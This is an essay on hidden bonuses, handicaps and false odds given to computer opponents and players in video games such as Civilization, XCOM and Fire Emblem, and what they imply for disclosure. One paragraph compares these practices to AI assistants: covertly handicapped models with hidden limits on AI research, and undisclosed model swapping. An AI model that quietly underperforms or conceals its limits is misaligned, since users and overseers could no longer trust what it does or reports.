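# Hidden advantages in game AI opponents and what they imply for disclosure by AI assistants

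## What hidden advantages are and why game designers use them

Video game designers have often given computer-controlled opponents advantages that the human player does not get, without saying so. In Street Fighter II, a fighting game that Capcom released in arcades in 1991, a human player must hold "down" for two seconds before the fighter Guile can perform one of his kicks, according to Digital Trends. Many players suspected that the computer's Guile did not have to wait, and in 2017 a programmer who was taking apart the original code to rebuild the game for modern machines confirmed it. The programmer's blog post, which Kotaku Australia quotes at length, explains that the computer's moves come from short scripts. The kick is a single instruction in such a script, so it cannot fail, and Guile can perform it while standing. The program also detects the human player's move as soon as the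 player enters it, before the first frame of animation appears, which gives it one extra frame to respond.

Guile's kick is a hidden advantage, which is a benefit that the software gives one side (extra resources, information, speed or luck) without telling the player. The computer's side usually gets it, though some games secretly help the human. Players and programmers call this "cheating", but the word is imprecise. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, an introduction for people who program game characters, asks whether it is cheating to make a computer character slightly stronger than the player, and whether the answer changes if the character carries an item that justifies the bonus. It is easier to start with what the favoured side receives than with what counts as cheating.

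### Kinds of advantage, and the handicap

The simplest hidden advantage is material help. A computer opponent may collect more income than the human player, pay less for soldiers or start with free units. The original Warcraft, a 1994 strategy game, went further, according to a story that Dill confirmed with Bob Fitch, the AI lead for Blizzard's strategy games. After a fixed time, the program began creating attackers just beyond where the player's units could see, without having to construct buildings or save money. It stopped when the player's defences were close to collapse, leaving the player to defeat the remaining attackers and win.

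An advantage in information is harder to spot. Strategy games cover the parts of the map that a player has not scouted with a "fog of war", but a program can ignore the fog because the game stores what lies underneath. Kohan 2, a strategy game that Dill worked on, did this to a limited extent. Every thirty seconds or so, the computer side had a random chance of exploring a spot with something good to find. It also kept a rough tally of enemy strength in each area, without the positions of individual units. Reviewers praised the game's AI, and none of them noticed either trick. By Dill's account, many of the clever behaviours they described were side effects of the cheating. In shooting games, the program has complete information from the start. Shamus (2009), in *AI Follies*, points out that the player's position is just another variable that the game tracks, so the designer has to decide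 when an enemy may act on it.

Guile's kick is an advantage in execution, meaning how fast or how precisely a side can act. Computer fighters in Street Fighter II also recover from being dizzied almost at once, while a human has to hammer the buttons for up to a couple of seconds. Another *AI Follies* post on Shamus Young's blog criticizes the shooter STALKER because the same gun was far more accurate in an enemy's hands than in the player's, even when the enemy was walking and the player was crouching to aim.

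Designers can also give an AI opponent better luck. When a game settles a battle or a tackle by a random draw, the designer can bias the draw, and a single biased result looks the same as ordinary bad luck. Players therefore struggle to tell whether the draws are biased or fair. Soren Johnson, the lead designer and AI programmer of the strategy game Civilization IV, discussed this problem in *Our Cheatin' Hearts* (2009), a column in Game Developer magazine. Johnson advised makers of sports games to watch how often a fumble or an ill-timed error hurts the player, because the computer is still "a black box" to the person playing.

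Finally, a studio can conceal that an opponent is a program by putting a bot, or computer-controlled player, in a match where people expect to play other people. The bot may get no bonus, so the word "advantage" fits less well here, but the studio gains an opponent whose defeat means more to the winner. Gomme (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI*, that some players take no joy in crushing what they believe to be a robot.

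A handicap, the reverse of all these, is a deliberate limit that makes a program perform below its ability. Shooters depend on handicaps. *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a set of University of Michigan lecture slides by Laird and Jamin, reproduces eleven rules by the game programmer Lars Lidén for being stupid on purpose. Under these rules, enemies should miss with the first shot, hold their fire when they first see the player, attack only a couple at a time while the rest look busy, and press hard until the player is near death, then ease off. In Half-Life, a 1998 shooter, enemy bullets could scatter by as much as 40 degrees. Another University of Michigan lecture describes a method in which the program calculates the chance of a hit from factors such as the enemy's skill, the range and the target's speed, then draws a random number to decide whether the shot hits. For a miss,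 the program picks a point outside the player's body but inside the player's field of view, so that the player sees the shot go by.

Designers can secretly give an AI opponent a handicap as well as a bonus, and the handicap flatters players while the bonus annoys them. Warcraft's attack waves used both, as the computer got free soldiers for the attack but went easy on the player at the end.

### Why a fair program makes a poor opponent

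Programs are bad at some of the tasks in a game and far too good at others. They are usually weakest at strategy. A computer ruler has to move many units across a large map that it can only partly see, and each turn it must choose from a huge number of possible orders with little computing time. Gomme adds that a full session can last for hours, so programmers are slow to find out whether a change has helped. Machine-learning systems had reached expert level at one strategy game by 2019, but Gomme judged in 2023 that no studio could afford the training. Johnson (2010) writes in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* that programs poorly handle trust and betrayal, long-term investments, wars on several fronts, and traps that any human would see.

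Players also excuse their own bad luck more readily than the computer's. Dill observes that a human player who fails to find any resources blames luck and starts another game. If the computer has the same bad luck, the player wins easily and concludes that the AI is stupid. Kohan 2's secret exploration was meant to prevent this. It limited how unlucky the computer could be, so that no game was spoiled because the computer's scouts had gone the wrong way.

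In shooters, computer opponents can be too good at aiming. Unless developers limit its accuracy, an enemy can hit the player from any distance the instant it has a clear line of fire, and players would soon stop enjoying that. Studios are selling an experience, so they make these enemies less accurate, just as they give extra gold to computer opponents in strategy games. The Michigan slides describe machine opponents as "babysitters, not ruthless opponents". Making enemies seem intelligent may not even require better AI. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams Part 1 The Lost Future of AI* says that testers at Bungie, the studio behind the Halo shooters, reported that enemies seemed more intelligent when the developers had only doubled their health.

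Bonuses cannot fix every weakness in a computer opponent. In Empire: Total War, the computer could not coordinate ships and soldiers well enough to invade from the sea. Johnson argues that no amount of extra money makes up for this weakness, because players who know about it stop defending their coasts, which shifts the game's whole strategic balance. The designers of Rise of Nations avoided the problem by changing the rules for everyone, so that soldiers turn into boats when they reach the shore. Secret help is therefore one of several remedies, and designers who use it have often chosen not to simplify the game.

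### "Good AI" and "fun AI"

In a 2008 talk to game developers, which Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose* reconstructs, Johnson called the two sides of the trade-off "good AI" and "fun AI". A good AI plays well, perhaps so well that it always wins. A fun AI, as Kartones Blog's *Good AI, but always Fun AI* paraphrases it, plays so that a skilled player, or one who has picked a low difficulty, can beat it. Johnson placed Civilization somewhere between the two. In one of the talk's examples, human players accept a computer rival's technology in exchange for peace, then invade on the next turn. Johnson would not let the computer do this to them, though it is sound play. The abstract for a later version of the talk, Johnson's *Playing to Lose* (posted in 2011), directly raises the question of whether designers want the AI to win.

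Not everyone accepts the distinction between "good" and "fun" AI. In a forum thread, CivFanatics' *Soren Johnson's Blog*, one player quoted with approval Johnson's aim that players should win "or at least understand why they lost", and another replied that the distinction had done much to break Civilization IV. The complaint has some merit, because a win is only worth having against an opponent that was trying. Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun*, written by the developers of the game Infected, reports that they reused an old program for the sequel. The program deliberately threw games, and beating it felt unrewarding. A fun opponent has to lose without seeming to let the player win, which gives designers a strong reason not to disclose its handicaps.

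### Difficulty levels, cheats and symmetrical games

Johnson's column argues that a bonus for the computer is not a cheat if the player has asked for a harder game. Players who choose a difficulty level are asking for extra challenge, whereas cheating depends on whether the game rewards successful play or arbitrarily punishes the player to keep the challenge up. Johnson admits that the line blurs in practice, and Dill gives an example. Many people will call it cheating if the computer gets cheaper units, but the same discount seems acceptable when players choose its size from a menu labeled "difficulty level".

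A player who picks "hard" from a difficulty menu has consented to a stronger opponent, but the menu doesn't by itself show where that strength comes from. The player may well expect an opponent that thinks better. In Halo, according to a developer writing in Game Developer, the biggest difference between the easy setting and the hardest is that enemies have more health. In a remark Gomme collected, a strategy player could not tell whether the tougher opponents were smarter or had more advantages, and would have been impressed if they were smarter. Other players said they would prefer an AI that did not cheat even if the outcome were exactly the same.

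Hidden advantages are most contentious in symmetrical games, where computer and human appear to play by the same rules for the same goal. Johnson's list of these includes StarCraft and Street Fighter but not Super Mario Bros. or Half-Life, where enemies are obstacles that the designer can tune at will and players don't expect them to follow the hero's rules. This creates a difficulty for designers, because symmetrical games are also where the program most needs help to compete. Gomme's thesis supports Johnson on what players expect. Gomme studied more than 200 forum comments about strategy games and found that players want an opponent in the same role to follow the same rules. The human could in principle load the saved game and take over the rival empire, so any difference in income looks like breaking the rules. Since the comments came from people airing grievances, they are better evidence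 of what offends players than of how many are offended.

Hidden advantages can also seem unfair in asymmetrical games, but there the standard of fairness comes from the game's fiction. Johnson says it would be bad design for guards in the stealth game Thief to instantly spot a player hiding in the shadows. Similarly, Švelch reports that some players of Alien: Isolation, a horror game in which a single creature hunts the player, find it unfair for the Alien to receive information from beyond its own senses.

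### Hidden, discoverable, stated

Players' reactions also depend on how easily they could have learned of an advantage. An advantage is *hidden* when an ordinary player can learn of it only by suspecting it or taking the program apart, as with Street Fighter II's extra frame. It is *discoverable* when a player can look it up in a manual, a settings file or a public wiki but can't see it on the screen, as with the discounts that Civilization gives its computer rulers. It is *stated at the moment of play* when the game shows the rule at work, as when Mario Kart visibly gives its strongest items to the drivers at the back.

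Hidden advantages tend not to stay hidden. The Michigan slides first tell students not to cheat, because players can detect it and will find the game unfair, and later tell them that cheating is fine if the user cannot detect it. Both pieces of advice depend on whether players can detect the cheating, which designers largely cannot control. Dill writes that Warcraft's trick "only works if the player remains ignorant". The internet has made players much harder to fool than they were in 1994, since one person with a disassembler can inform everyone else. Johnson calls transparency "the antidote to suspicion and distrust", but says in the same column that hidden bonuses are sometimes still necessary.

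These practices have close counterparts in AI assistants. A developer can handicap a model by limiting what it does on certain requests, as with the hidden limits on AI research in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A developer can also change the model behind a familiar name, or have software choose a different model for each request. Users may then be wrong about which model is answering them, much as a player can be wrong about a bot. Results that people credit to a model may also depend heavily on scaffolding, the software around the model that helps it do a task by providing tools, memory, prompts or added information. As in games, developers can be more or less open about all this. They can say nothing, disclose it in a system card (the document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards), or tell the user alongside the answer.

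## Civilization: which computer bonuses players accepted

Civilization is a series of turn-based strategy games in which the player leads a people from its first city to the space age, usually against computer rivals. The first game came out in 1991 and the seventh in 2025. Computer rulers have had help from the start, although the game looks symmetrical because every ruler founds cities, raises armies and researches technologies. In the 2009 Game Developer column, Johnson, who also worked on the AI of Civilization III, sorted that help by how players reacted to it. He relied on his memory of complaints rather than a survey, but other records from players let us check parts of his account.

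### Discounts, free units and instant Wonders

Players accept discounts more readily than other computer bonuses. On the higher difficulty levels, a computer opponent pays less for units, buildings and technologies, with larger discounts at each level. On the lowest levels it gets a penalty instead. Johnson explains that a turn-based game needs this because players can think about each turn for as long as they like, whereas in a real-time game the human's limited speed and attention help the computer. By Johnson's account, the discounts never caused much anger, because they are too small to notice on any one turn and players who look into the details usually see why they exist.

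Players disliked two of the computer's bonuses in the first game. The computer could create units for free under the fog of war, and it occasionally received a finished Wonder. Wonders are great buildings, such as the Hanging Gardens, that only one city in the world can build, so nations race for them. A rival's instant Wonder could waste many turns of a player's work. Johnson adds that players minded much less when a computer ruler won the race through steady discounts.

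Players have since worked out the routine behind the instant Wonders. At the start of each turn, the program picks a city and a Wonder at random. The Wonder appears if the city belongs to a computer nation with the right technology and has enough people. The program makes one such attempt per turn on the easiest level, and one more for each level above it. The computer nation pays some gold, but never more than a third of its treasury. On the two easiest levels, the program skips nearly any Wonder that the human is building. The programmers seem to have known which bonuses would hurt players most, and to have protected only beginners from them. A player's guide to a console version, kept by the Video Games Museum, warns that on King, the second-hardest level, rivals often get a Wonder first, "probably while you were building it".

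Johnson's claim about discounts needs a limit, however, because a discount of two thirds was evidently large enough for players to notice and count as cheating. *CIV FAQ* (stanworthdjh, 1993), a collection of players' tips posted to the Usenet discussion network, lists seven answers to the question "How does the computer cheat?" They include not only random Wonders but also city improvements at a third of the normal cost on the hardest level, and technologies that arrive "at silly rates".

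The longer *Civilization FAQ*, a later edition by the same compilers, lists nine items and makes one correction. Players had thought that any computer piece could make diplomatic contact, but they now believed that the computer's diplomats teleported to wherever it had a piece and stole technology from there. Neither edition lists the free units under the fog, perhaps because players could not see them appear. Both say that the computer's cheating gives players a good excuse to cheat without guilt.

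### The same help in small and large portions

Two bonuses of equal value can look quite different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer nation makes 12 points of production a turn, or 1,200 points over 100 turns. With a 20% discount on everything it builds, it can build what would normally take 1,200 ÷ 0.8 = 1,500 points, so the discount is worth 300 points. If the nation instead got no discount but received one free Wonder that normally takes 300 points, it would also end up with 1,500 points' worth of goods.

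The discount gives the rival an average of three extra points a turn. A soldier that normally requires 60 points takes the rival four turns to build instead of five, but the player normally can't see the rival's production and so has nothing to compare that with. The free Wonder gives the rival all 300 points in a single turn, and the player is bound to hear about it.

Size per turn is only part of the explanation, because the discount can also make the player lose a Wonder. Suppose both nations start the 300-point Wonder together and the player makes 14 points a turn, enough to finish in 22 turns. The computer would need 25 turns without the discount, but with it the Wonder takes only 240 points and the computer finishes in 20. The player loses the race and nearly all the work, just as if the computer had been given the Wonder on turn 20.

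A rival with no discount and 15 points a turn would also have finished on turn 20, so the player has seen nothing that is impossible under the ordinary rules. A gift, however, can complete the Wonder in a city that had not started building it, which those rules don't allow. Players can therefore mistake a computer with a discount for a better player, but a gift like this shows them that the computer isn't following the same rules.

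A forum poster offered a different explanation in *Settler's edition announced*, a discussion of rules that hold back whoever is leading. The poster argued that "losing something you already have" frustrates people, but that they accept it as natural when it is "harder to get something new". A half-built Wonder may well feel like something the player already has. But in the example the player loses a nearly finished Wonder in both cases, so this cannot be the only reason one loss feels worse.

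### Wars and trades that felt unfair

Johnson found that players could also feel cheated when the computer used a strategy they would have used themselves. The programmers of the first game hard-wired the computer rulers to declare war on the human if the human was leading by 1900 AD. Players felt the computer rulers were ganging up on them, although most would have attacked the leader without hesitation in a game against other people.

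Johnson treats this as a legitimate strategy, but the players had a point, because the rule applied specifically to a *human* leader. Johnson's own remedy implies the same, since by Civilization III the designers guaranteed that computer rulers ignored whether an opponent was human when they conducted diplomacy.

Players still complained under the new rule. Civilization III let rulers trade almost anything, including technologies, maps and gold. Skilled players learned to demand full price from rich rivals and to take whatever poor ones could pay. Johnson's team programmed the computer to use the same tactic. The computer nations then traded so freely that they all stayed at about the same level of technology, and players concluded that these nations had formed a cartel against them.

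Johnson's *Old World Designer Notes #10* (2021), written about a later strategy game, explains how computer nations produced this cartel-like result without conspiring, each acting for itself. A nation that sells a technology still has it afterwards. The only drawback is that a rival gets it too, and if one nation refuses to sell, another will take the payment. If six computer nations each discover a different technology and then swap, each has six technologies after researching only one, while a human who didn't trade has only one.

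For Civilization IV, the designers weakened this trade. Johnson explained the decision differently in 2009 and 2021. In the 2009 column, Johnson wrote that the team "intentionally crippled" the computer nations' ability to trade with one another so that players would stop suspecting them. Johnson reasoned that a designer should ask what the game is like for the player, not whether the AI is playing fairly. According to the 2021 notes, rulers refused to trade technology with nations they disliked or with whoever was in the lead, and these limits applied equally to humans and computers. Johnson wrote in those notes that the computer nations had been playing optimally and that "the rules were bad".

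According to the later account, the players were wrong about a cartel, but they had noticed a real fault in that anyone who did not enjoy haggling fell behind. Weaker trading was only a partial cure because the best strategy in Civilization IV was still to contact every ruler as often as possible and take the best deal, which Johnson compares to using a vending machine. Old World has no bargaining table.

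Players may find optimal play suspicious when a computer does it. A reader commenting on Johnson's 2008 talk on Designer Notes argues that if the computer made peace in exchange for a technology and then invaded, as human players do, it would seem robotic. In *The AI Is Still Bad?*, a CivFanatics thread about Civilization VII, one player recalls that people often criticized Civilization V's computer rulers for playing too hard to win instead of acting like historical leaders.

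### Is the player always right?

Johnson's column concludes that when the question is one of fairness, "the player is always right". This makes better sense as advice to designers: if players keep wondering whether a game is fair, the game has a problem, whatever its code does. It can't be a claim about what the program did, since there was no cartel in Civilization III. A studio that sells entertainment has good reason to follow this advice. But the advice doesn't cover what to do when players disagree, and it may lead a studio to change a sound rule because players have misunderstood it.

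It is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's other claim, that transparency cures suspicion. If players of Civilization III were suspicious because they could not see why the trades happened, the designers could have shown them the reasons, but they changed the trades instead. The column even recommends that the makers of the puzzle game Puzzle Quest, whom players accused of cheating, should have secretly reserved lucky results for the human.

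The two claims are consistent if Johnson's aim is to prevent suspicion, whether by showing players the rule or by removing whatever looks suspicious. Either method may satisfy a designer who only wants contented players, but only showing the rule helps a player who wants to know what the program is doing. Removing what looks suspicious can also backfire when somebody reads the code.

Openness also has limits. The blog post *When losing in games is NOT fun* describes a match of Sins of a Solar Empire, a space strategy game, against a single computer opponent on the second-hardest level. After two and a half hours, the blogger was winning the war when the computer won by diplomacy. The blogger reloaded, moved the cursor over a portrait on the relationship screen, and saw the words "AI Relationship Bonus: +10". The computer had been earning diplomatic points for good relations with the blogger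 while the two were at war.

The blogger took the blame for leaving that kind of victory on and for missing what the bonus meant, but still felt cheated. Sid Meier, who created Civilization, has observed that players tend to feel cheated when a die roll goes against them. The case is only a partial exception to Johnson's rule, because the blogger did not understand the bonus until the match was lost. A label that players have to look for may explain a defeat without making it feel fairer. We can't tell from this match whether a clear warning at the start would have worked better.

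### What Civilization VI and VII tell players

Recent games in the series show some of the computer players' bonuses on screen. In *What exactly are the advantages of each difficulty?*, a forum thread about Civilization VI, a player on the Immortal level noticed that enemy units had three extra points of combat strength, which the game labelled as coming from "difficulty". Another player welcomed the bonus. Since Civilization V, a tile has normally held only one military unit, so a computer ruler gains little from extra units it cannot bring to the front and benefits more from stronger ones.

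A third player asked why the other bonuses were "kept secret" and missing from the manual. The game stated the combat bonus during play, but players found some of the others in its data files. One of these gives computer nations an extra settler from Emperor, the sixth of eight levels, so they can found a second city early. One poster called this a "big red flag", because older games gave the extra settler only at the top level, and inferred that the new AI must be weaker. Another deleted the settler line from the file and kept the remaining bonuses.

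Even the files were hard to interpret. The entry for the science bonus lists a starting value of 0 and an "extra" of 8, and the player who found it did not know what the 8 meant. Taefin, a player who published a modification for Civilization VII, explains that game's similar formula as the starting value plus the extra times the difficulty level. In Civilization VI, levels are counted from the default, so Emperor, two levels above it, gives a science bonus of 0 + 8 × 2 = 16%. The extra for production is 20, so the production bonus at Emperor is 40%.

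Civilization VII has six difficulty levels. According to Gameranx, a higher level only raises computer rulers' bonuses to production, gold, science, culture, starting units and combat strength, and does not change how the rulers behave. Governor, the second-lowest level, gives neither side an advantage. Notes for one early update also listed the experience bonus for the computer's army commanders at every level, from minus 20% on the lowest to plus 100% on Deity, the highest.

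Players argued over these bonuses within days of the game's release. In *The AI Is Still Bad?*, one player objected that computer units on Deity get a flat eight points of extra combat strength, whereas in Civilization IV "a swordsman is a swordsman". The same player called the economic bonuses "fine" and accepted facing more enemy bowmen, but considered it cheating to lose to an identical bowman "just because".

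Another player replied that the computer had cheated even more in Civilization IV. Armies could pile up on one tile in that game, so a computer that built twice as many units had much the same advantage as one with stronger units. A later poster listed the computer's bonuses on the game's Deity level, including four free combat units, 40% less production needed to build units and 30% more science. Posters disagreed about whether players had noticed those bonuses at the time. One thought they were less obvious than today's, and another thought they were very obvious.

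This dispute follows the same pattern as the Wonders. The old bonus looks like good play, because a rival with a better economy could field twice as many swordsmen. Good play can't explain why one swordsman beats an identical one, and the new bonus shows up in every battle. Transparency seems to have done part of what Johnson expected, since the objector knew the exact size of the combat bonus and had no need to suspect anything. But knowing its size did not make the bonus acceptable, and the game may have drawn more attention to it by showing it in each fight.

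Knowing about a bonus does let players ask for a specific change. In June 2025, *Update 1.2.2* (2025) from Firaxis, the studio that makes the series, added a "Custom" difficulty to single-player games, which lets players set each of the computer's bonuses separately. Firaxis marked the option as influenced by the community. Its example was a player who dislikes the economic bonuses on Deity but enjoys the challenge in combat, the reverse of the forum complaint. Separate settings meant the studio no longer had to decide which kind of player was right about fairness.

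Some players want the computer to have more help. Taefin's modification raises most of the production and income bonuses on Deity from 80% to 120%, and the gold bonus to 200%. Taefin reported surprisingly large enemy armies, and could not tell whether a production bonus above 99% had made the computer's units free. Players cannot always tell from a published percentage how the program applies it. Another player suggested up to a hundred further levels above Deity, each with a standard bonus, so that everyone could find a level hard enough to beat them. These players accept an unequal contest when they choose the inequality themselves, which supports Johnson's distinction between difficulty and cheating.

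Bonuses did not satisfy players who wanted a more capable opponent. The person who started the thread had played two games in which no computer nation settled nearly as many cities as the rules allowed, and wanted an AI that could "play the game" more than a harder one. Firaxis has acknowledged that the computer struggles to keep up on the higher levels, where players exploit percentage bonuses that stack. The studio responded by removing almost all of those bonuses. It has also become open about the computer's aggression, which players of the first game had to discover for themselves. Firaxis' *Civilization VII* patch notes (2026) announced a fix in July because computer opponents "weren't declaring war as often as expected".

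## Hidden help for the player in XCOM, Fire Emblem and other games

Some games secretly help the human player instead of the computer, often by changing the odds. Meier explained why in a keynote at the 2010 Game Developers Conference, using the example of Civilization Revolution, a simpler Civilization for game consoles. Before a battle, the game showed each unit's strength. If an attacker with a strength of 1.5 met a defender with 0.5, the odds were three to one, so the attacker should have won three times in four. According to Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology*, testers expected to win all of these battles, and Meier changed the calculation so that they won more often.

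The testers didn't object to luck that favoured them, and thought it reasonable to win occasionally at odds of one to three. "Something is going on there. But it's not mathematics," Meier said in the talk, according to VentureBeat. Testers also accepted some defeats at two to one, but they expected to win at 20 to 10, which is the same ratio with a bigger gap between the numbers.

Meier then made the result depend on earlier battles too, because players who lost several two-to-one fights in a row became frustrated. With fair odds, a player loses a two-to-one battle one time in three, so the chance of losing three in a row is 1/27, and a player can expect two or three such runs in a hundred battles.

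Rob Pardo of Blizzard described a similar remedy at the same conference. In World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, players blamed the random number generator when they killed many monsters without finding the item they needed. Pardo's team made the item more likely to appear after every kill until it was certain, and then reset the chance.

Accounts differ on how much hidden help Meier gave players. According to *'Sid Meier's Memoir' by Sid Meier* (2026), a review of Meier's autobiography, many of the games guarantee a win at odds of three to one or better.

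### The "unholy alliance"

Meier called the relationship between designer and player an "unholy alliance". Game Developer's report on the talk describes this as an unwritten agreement in which the designer treats the player as the star of the game and as good at playing it, while the player agrees to believe in the game's world. TechRadar's *Civilization designer* describes the designer's half as a willingness to defy logic and the laws of mathematics to give players what they expect. Each party can ruin the game for the other, players by quitting and designers by making bad decisions, which Meier compared to the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War.

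Meier had noticed that players judge good and bad luck differently. They credit rewards to their own clever strategy, but after a setback they complain that the game is broken or the computer is cheating. Nobody had ever written to him to complain about winning too much. If Meier is right, players will often complain about honest bad luck but rarely about secret help. But having few complaints is weak evidence that players would agree to secret help, since those who get it don't know about it.

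Civilization Revolution at least showed strengths, not a percentage, so the designers could change the formula without putting a false number on the screen. Johnson had tried the opposite remedy in Civilization IV, whose help mode showed the exact chance of winning a battle. In Game Developer's *GD Column 9* (2009), Johnson reported that this "drastically increased player satisfaction" with combat. The column also suggests a virtual "deck of dice", which would keep the spread of rolls exactly even. Like Meier's change, this would prevent long runs of bad luck, but players could know the rule.

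### Fire Emblem's two-number roll

Fire Emblem, a Japanese series of tactical war games, shows the player the percentage chance that an attack will hit before it is made, but in most of the games that percentage is wrong. Mistakes can have lasting consequences, because a soldier who dies in battle usually stays dead for the rest of the campaign.

*Victory Probability in the Fire Emblem Arena* (Brockmann, 2018) explains that the first five Fire Emblem games showed the true chance of hitting. The program drew one whole number from 0 to 99, and the attack hit if the number was below the displayed rate. Starting with The Binding Blade in 2002, most of the games have drawn two numbers and compared their average with the displayed rate. The average falls near the middle of the range more often than near the ends, just as two dice add up to 7 more often than to 2 or 12. An attack shown at 90% misses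 only if the two numbers average 90 or more, which takes two high draws.

If the displayed chance is p and each draw is a number between 0 and 1, every pair of draws is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the attack hits if the two numbers add up to less than 2p. When p is at most one half, the hits form a right-angled triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 2p, so the real chance of a hit is ½ × (2p)² = 2p². When p is above one half, the misses form a right-angled triangle in the opposite corner, with two sides of length 2(1 − p), so the real chance of a hit is 1 − 2(1 − p)².

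A displayed 90% is therefore really 1 − 2 × 0.1² = 98%, and a displayed 25% is 2 × 0.25² = 12.5%. Because the games use whole numbers, the exact values are slightly higher, at 98.10% and 12.75% in the fan-maintained table on Fire Emblem Wiki's *True hit* page. At a displayed 99%, only one of the 10,000 possible pairs, a double 99, misses.

Both armies roll this way, but the rule usually helps the player, whose soldiers tend to be accurate and hard to hit. A human who sees poor odds can also choose another attack. Suppose the player makes 20 attacks at a displayed 90%, and the enemies make 20 at a displayed 25%. If the displayed chances were true, the player would miss twice on average and the enemies would hit five times. With the two-number roll, the player misses about 0.4 times and the enemies hit about 2.5 times. The rule would hurt a player who relied on long shots, since a displayed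 40% is really about 32%.

Some later Fire Emblem games give the player less help. In Fates, Shadows of Valentia and Engage, the displayed hit chance is accurate below 50% and too low above it. Players have proposed two formulas for the upper half. Brockmann cites research by a fan who found a weighted average of two draws, in which one counts three times as much as the other. The wiki instead gives a single draw and a formula with a sine curve. The difference hardly matters in play, because a displayed 90% comes out at about 97.3% by the first method and 97.05% by the second. The bigger change is in defence, because an enemy with a displayed 25% chance now hits 25% of the time.

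Some game makers dislike the false numbers. In *LYING TO PLAYERS*, a thread on a forum for amateur game makers, Red_Nova understood the motive, since permanently losing a soldier to an attack with a 30% chance feels unfair. (Under the two-number roll, a displayed 30% is really about 18%.) But Red_Nova objected to showing players incorrect information, and proposed displaying the real number or a range, or reworking the calculation.

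### XCOM's aim bonuses

XCOM, a Firaxis series about soldiers fighting an alien invasion, also displays a chance to hit before each shot, but the number is not always accurate. In the interview *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, the lead designer of XCOM 2 (2016) said that players see an 85% chance as close to 100% and expect the shot to hit, rather than thinking of the 15% chance of missing. Several such misses in a row therefore make the game feel punitive. On the lower difficulty settings, Firaxis raised the real chance to match how players felt about the number, so a displayed 85% is often closer to 95%.

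Players had already found similar bonuses in the code of the previous game, XCOM: Enemy Unknown (2012). The UFOpaedia wiki page *Difficulty (EU2012)* lists the bonuses for the Normal setting, which apply when the player has four or fewer soldiers. A soldier's real chance to hit is 1.2 times the displayed chance. Each consecutive miss adds 15 percentage points to any shot with at least a 50% chance, and each consecutive alien hit lowers the aliens' chance to hit by 10 points. The Easy setting gives still more help to a squad of three or fewer. The two hardest settings, Classic and Impossible, give none of these bonuses.

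Mirado, in *XCOM 2 Is (Un)Fair*, a post on the gaming site Giant Bomb, published the figures for XCOM 2 after searching its settings files and code:

| Setting | Real chance on a first shot | Added after each miss | Added for each soldier short of four | Taken off enemy aim after each enemy hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie | 1.2 × displayed | 10 points | 15 points | 10 points (squads under five) |
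| Veteran | 1.1 × displayed | 10 points | 10 points | none |
| Commander | as displayed | 15 points | none | none |
| Legend | as displayed | none | none | none |

The bonuses for misses and missing soldiers apply only to shots with a displayed chance above 50%, and they can't raise a shot above 95%. On Rookie, 85% × 1.2 comes to 102%, which the limit cuts to 95%, the figure Solomon gave. The bonuses make runs of misses much rarer. If a displayed 70% were the true chance, a player would miss three shots in a row about once in 37 attempts. On Rookie, the real chances for those three shots are 84%, 94% and 95%, so the player misses all three about once in 2,000 attempts.

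Firaxis did not describe this consistently. Garth DeAngelis, XCOM 2's lead producer, said in PCGamesN's *XCOM 2 out of concealment* that the displayed chances were always accurate, and that players doubted them because a rare miss at 95% is so memorable. His claim about accuracy is true on Legend, and on Commander until the player misses a shot, but for the easier settings it conflicts with Solomon's account and the game's files. Shortly before release, a forum poster had reported hearing on a Firaxis broadcast that the normal setting would no longer cheat in the player's favour.

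Hidden help can lead players to think that accurate odds are rigged. Drawing on experience of moderating XCOM forums, Aegeri (2016) wrote in *Aliens have defeated this thread* that an "astounding" number of people thought Normal had the correct odds and Classic was cheating, because they missed shots at 80% on Classic. Some changed their minds only after somebody quoted the game's code to them. With a small squad on Normal, a displayed 80% was really about 95%, so players who were used to Normal missed these shots about four times as often on Classic as they expected.

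Even players who knew about the bonuses had trouble remembering how they worked. In the same thread, a poster named Garthor insisted that Normal gave no help until the squad was down to three soldiers. After Aegeri corrected this, Garthor admitted to a poor memory and pointed out that the wiki article cited Garthor as a source.

Another poster defended evening out luck, but objected to doing so much of it on a setting called Normal. The poster argued that many online games space out critical hits because a long lucky streak can ruin a match between two people. The poster also suggested an open alternative, giving players a few points to spend on the rolls that mattered most.

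Firaxis could also have shown the real chance. A player in *Question about character losses and added difficulty*, a thread on another studio's forum, wrote that a studio that wants to help players on the easier settings should "show it on screen". But Solomon's reasoning suggests that players who already treat 85% as nearly certain would treat a displayed 95% as completely certain, and would be just as angry when the shot missed. Johnson also wrote that people consider odds of 99% as safe as 100%. Displaying the lower number keeps players expecting some risk, even though the hidden bonus removes most of it.

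This is a serious argument for the false display, but it assumes that players never learn what the numbers mean. Aegeri's forum users had become used to the real chances on Normal difficulty, which suggests that players do learn from experience.

### Scheurle's collection of hidden mechanics

False odds are one of many such tricks. In September 2017 the game designer Jennifer Scheurle asked other developers on Twitter for "brilliant mechanics" that games hide from players to create a certain feeling. Kotaku reported that Scheurle's own examples were Assassin's Creed and Doom, which make the player's last bit of health more durable than it should be, so players survive many fights they seemed about to lose. In a talk the following year, Scheurle described the Assassin's Creed trick differently, as a last block of health that refills faster than the others.

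Thousands of likes and replies followed. Several of the replies came from people who had worked on the shooter BioShock. Its creator, Ken Levine, wrote that an enemy's first shot at the player always missed, so that damage never came without warning. He thought, but was not certain, that the team had fully implemented this. According to Game Developer's *Tricks of the trade*, Paul Hellquist, another BioShock developer, added that a player who was about to die became invulnerable for one or two seconds. In the same series, the huge armoured enemies called Big Daddies move more slowly when the player is facing away from them.

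Other tricks forgive small errors. Platform games such as Rayman let a character jump just after running off a ledge. Designers call this "coyote time", after the cartoon coyote who hangs in the air before falling. A stranger example is Hi Octane, a 1995 racing game whose vehicles, including a big truck and a hovercar, all handle exactly alike. According to Alex Trowers, one of its designers, the different shapes and a display of each vehicle's statistics were enough to convince players that the vehicles differed.

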